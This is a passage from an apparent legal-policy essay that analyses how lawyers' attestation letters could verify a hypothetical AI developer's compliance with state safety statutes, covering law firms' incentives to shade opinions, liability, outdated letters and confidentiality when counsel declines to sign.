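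Insurance comes up more often because policies usually run for a year, and an insurer could refuse to renew without a fresh letter. But the insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, which limits its interest in a strict letter. A $500 million policy would cover less than half of even the smallest property loss that the statutes count as catastrophic. Insurers may also prefer to exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, and to buy only from frontier developers with explicit cover for AI-related risks. A developer that wanted the government's business would then need a policy, and might need the letter to get one.

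None of these buyers represents the people who would suffer most if a model helped someone release a pathogen. Unlike investors, who can buy a different bond if they distrust one, these people bought nothing from Ferncastle and have no closing at which to object.

A regulator could object on their behalf if the law made the letter a condition of operating. Illinois legislators could do this by requiring an attestation each time a developer renews its disclosure statement, which it must do at least once a year. Under the present law, a state official would have little reason to rely on a letter from Ferncastle's lawyers, much as the IRS decides for itself whether a bond is tax-exempt.

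Ferncastle itself might use the letter most. If the company announced that it had followed its framework and this proved false, it could produce the letter as evidence that it had spoken reasonably and in good faith, which is a defense under both statutes. The defense covers only the false statement, so the state could still seek a penalty for breaking the framework. But the defense still gives Ferncastle a reason to prefer a firm that doesn't examine its compliance too closely.

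### Four clients

A firm specializing in these letters might have only four clients. Assume that they pay equal fees, F, and that half of the firm's other clients would leave if a false letter for one of them came to light. In the earlier formula, which weighs the fee lost by refusing against the fees lost after exposure, shading pays when the chance of discovery, p, is below

1/(s(n − 1)) = 1/(0.5 × 3) ≈ 67 percent.

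Looking at fees alone, such a firm would refuse to shade its opinion only if it put the chance of discovery at roughly two in three or higher, and few people who falsify a letter expect to be caught that often.

Liability improves matters. If the firm would also have to pay damages equal to one client's fee whenever a false letter was exposed, shading pays only when

F > p × (1.5F + F), or p < 1/2.5 = 40 percent.

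The damages would have to equal 98 clients' fees, or $49 million at $500,000 per letter, to deter the firm as strongly as lost business deters a bond firm with 200 clients. A large law firm's insurance might cover that amount, but the coverage would remove much of the deterrent unless the insurer responded by raising premiums or requiring internal review.

The 40 percent figure also assumes that exposure always leads to damages. Alder can recover only if it relied on the letter and lost something as a result. If Ferncastle skipped a safety test and no harm followed, the letter was false but Alder has no loss to claim. If only one exposed falsehood in ten leads to damages, the expected liability falls to a tenth of F, and the threshold rises again to 1/1.6, or about 63 percent. A contract could fix this by setting a sum the firm must pay for a careless false statement whether or not anyone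 was harmed, though the firm would charge more for the letter and its insurer might object.

A general law firm may be safer than a specialist auditor for a different reason. Suppose it has 60 other clients that pay the same fee, and 5 percent of them would leave after a scandal, perhaps because banks had become wary of the firm's opinions. The firm would then expect to lose three more clients, which lowers the threshold to 1/4.5, or about 22 percent, if it pays no damages. As in a bond firm, though, the prospect of losing clients protects Alder only if someone other than the partner who depends on Ferncastle must approve the letter.

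### A letter dated July 14

A finding about an AI developer can go out of date much sooner than one about a bond, and the four parts of Ferncastle's letter would do so at different rates.

The opinion on incidents and the confirmation about conduct would stay true, since they cover only January to June, but they would matter less to Alder by the autumn. The opinion on the framework could go out of date overnight. Because Ferncastle has 30 days to publish a material change, it could drop a commitment on August 1 and keep the old version on its website until August 31. A second hospital that read the letter on August 20 would think the commitment was still in force. A finding about a particular model's risk may not apply to the next update.

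Alder could ask for a new letter whenever something important changes. The Denver bank in the Winter Park case got new letters each time it bought notes or bonds. One possible trigger comes from the statutes, which require a developer to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model. But the developer's own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Alder would do better to name the triggers in its contract, such as any change to the model's safeguards, and to make Ferncastle responsible for telling Alder when one occurs.

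Correcting a letter that was wrong from the start is more awkward. According to NABL, bond lawyers have in several instances felt compelled to withdraw an opinion after the bonds were issued, to stop new buyers from relying on it. They seldom need to do so after a bad tax audit, because the settlement usually keeps the interest tax-exempt, which makes the opinion correct. But if Ferncastle's letter wrongly said that a test took place in February, no settlement could make that statement true.

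### What counsel may not tell

When bond lawyers withdraw an opinion, professional rules may forbid them from explaining why. The client may dispute that withdrawal is necessary, or blame counsel for the mistake. The same duty of confidentiality would apply to Ferncastle's lawyers, and it would matter even more if they refused to sign an opinion at all.

Suppose the lawyers discover that Ferncastle released its third model two days before it finished testing for biological weapons risk, and they decline to give the confirmation. Ferncastle tells Alder that the lawyers need more time, then goes to another firm and gives it less information. The first firm ordinarily may not warn Alder or the Attorney General. The ABA's model confidentiality rule permits disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, but a late test would seldom meet that standard. The Illinois act's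 protections for employees who report safety concerns would not obviously help either, because they concern a developer's employees, not its outside lawyers.

An auditor's work is more open to outsiders than a lawyer's, at least in principle. The Illinois audit must produce a public report, though a redacted one, and legislators allowed for the possibility that state officials would obtain the auditor's working papers. A developer would resist handing over its lawyers' notes, and the law would often let it refuse. A company that suspected it had broken its framework might hire a law firm to investigate precisely to keep the findings private.

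Secrecy can help counsel learn the truth. An engineer may admit to a company lawyer that she saw the false log entry on May 1, but keep quiet if she thinks her words will go straight to the state. Counsel who hears the truth can at least press Ferncastle to report the incident and correct its procedures. A regulator might reasonably accept losing some information in exchange, but not if the developer could keep counsel's refusal to issue a letter secret and find a more obliging firm.

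The engagement letter could address the worst of this before the work begins. Ferncastle would agree that counsel must notify Alder and a named state official within a week of declining to sign, resigning or later withdrawing the letter. Counsel would not have to give reasons, so the engineer's account would stay confidential, but the official would know whom to question. Ferncastle would have little reason to accept this term voluntarily, but Alder could make it a condition of the sale, or a legislature could require it of any firm whose letter a developer meant to use in its defense.
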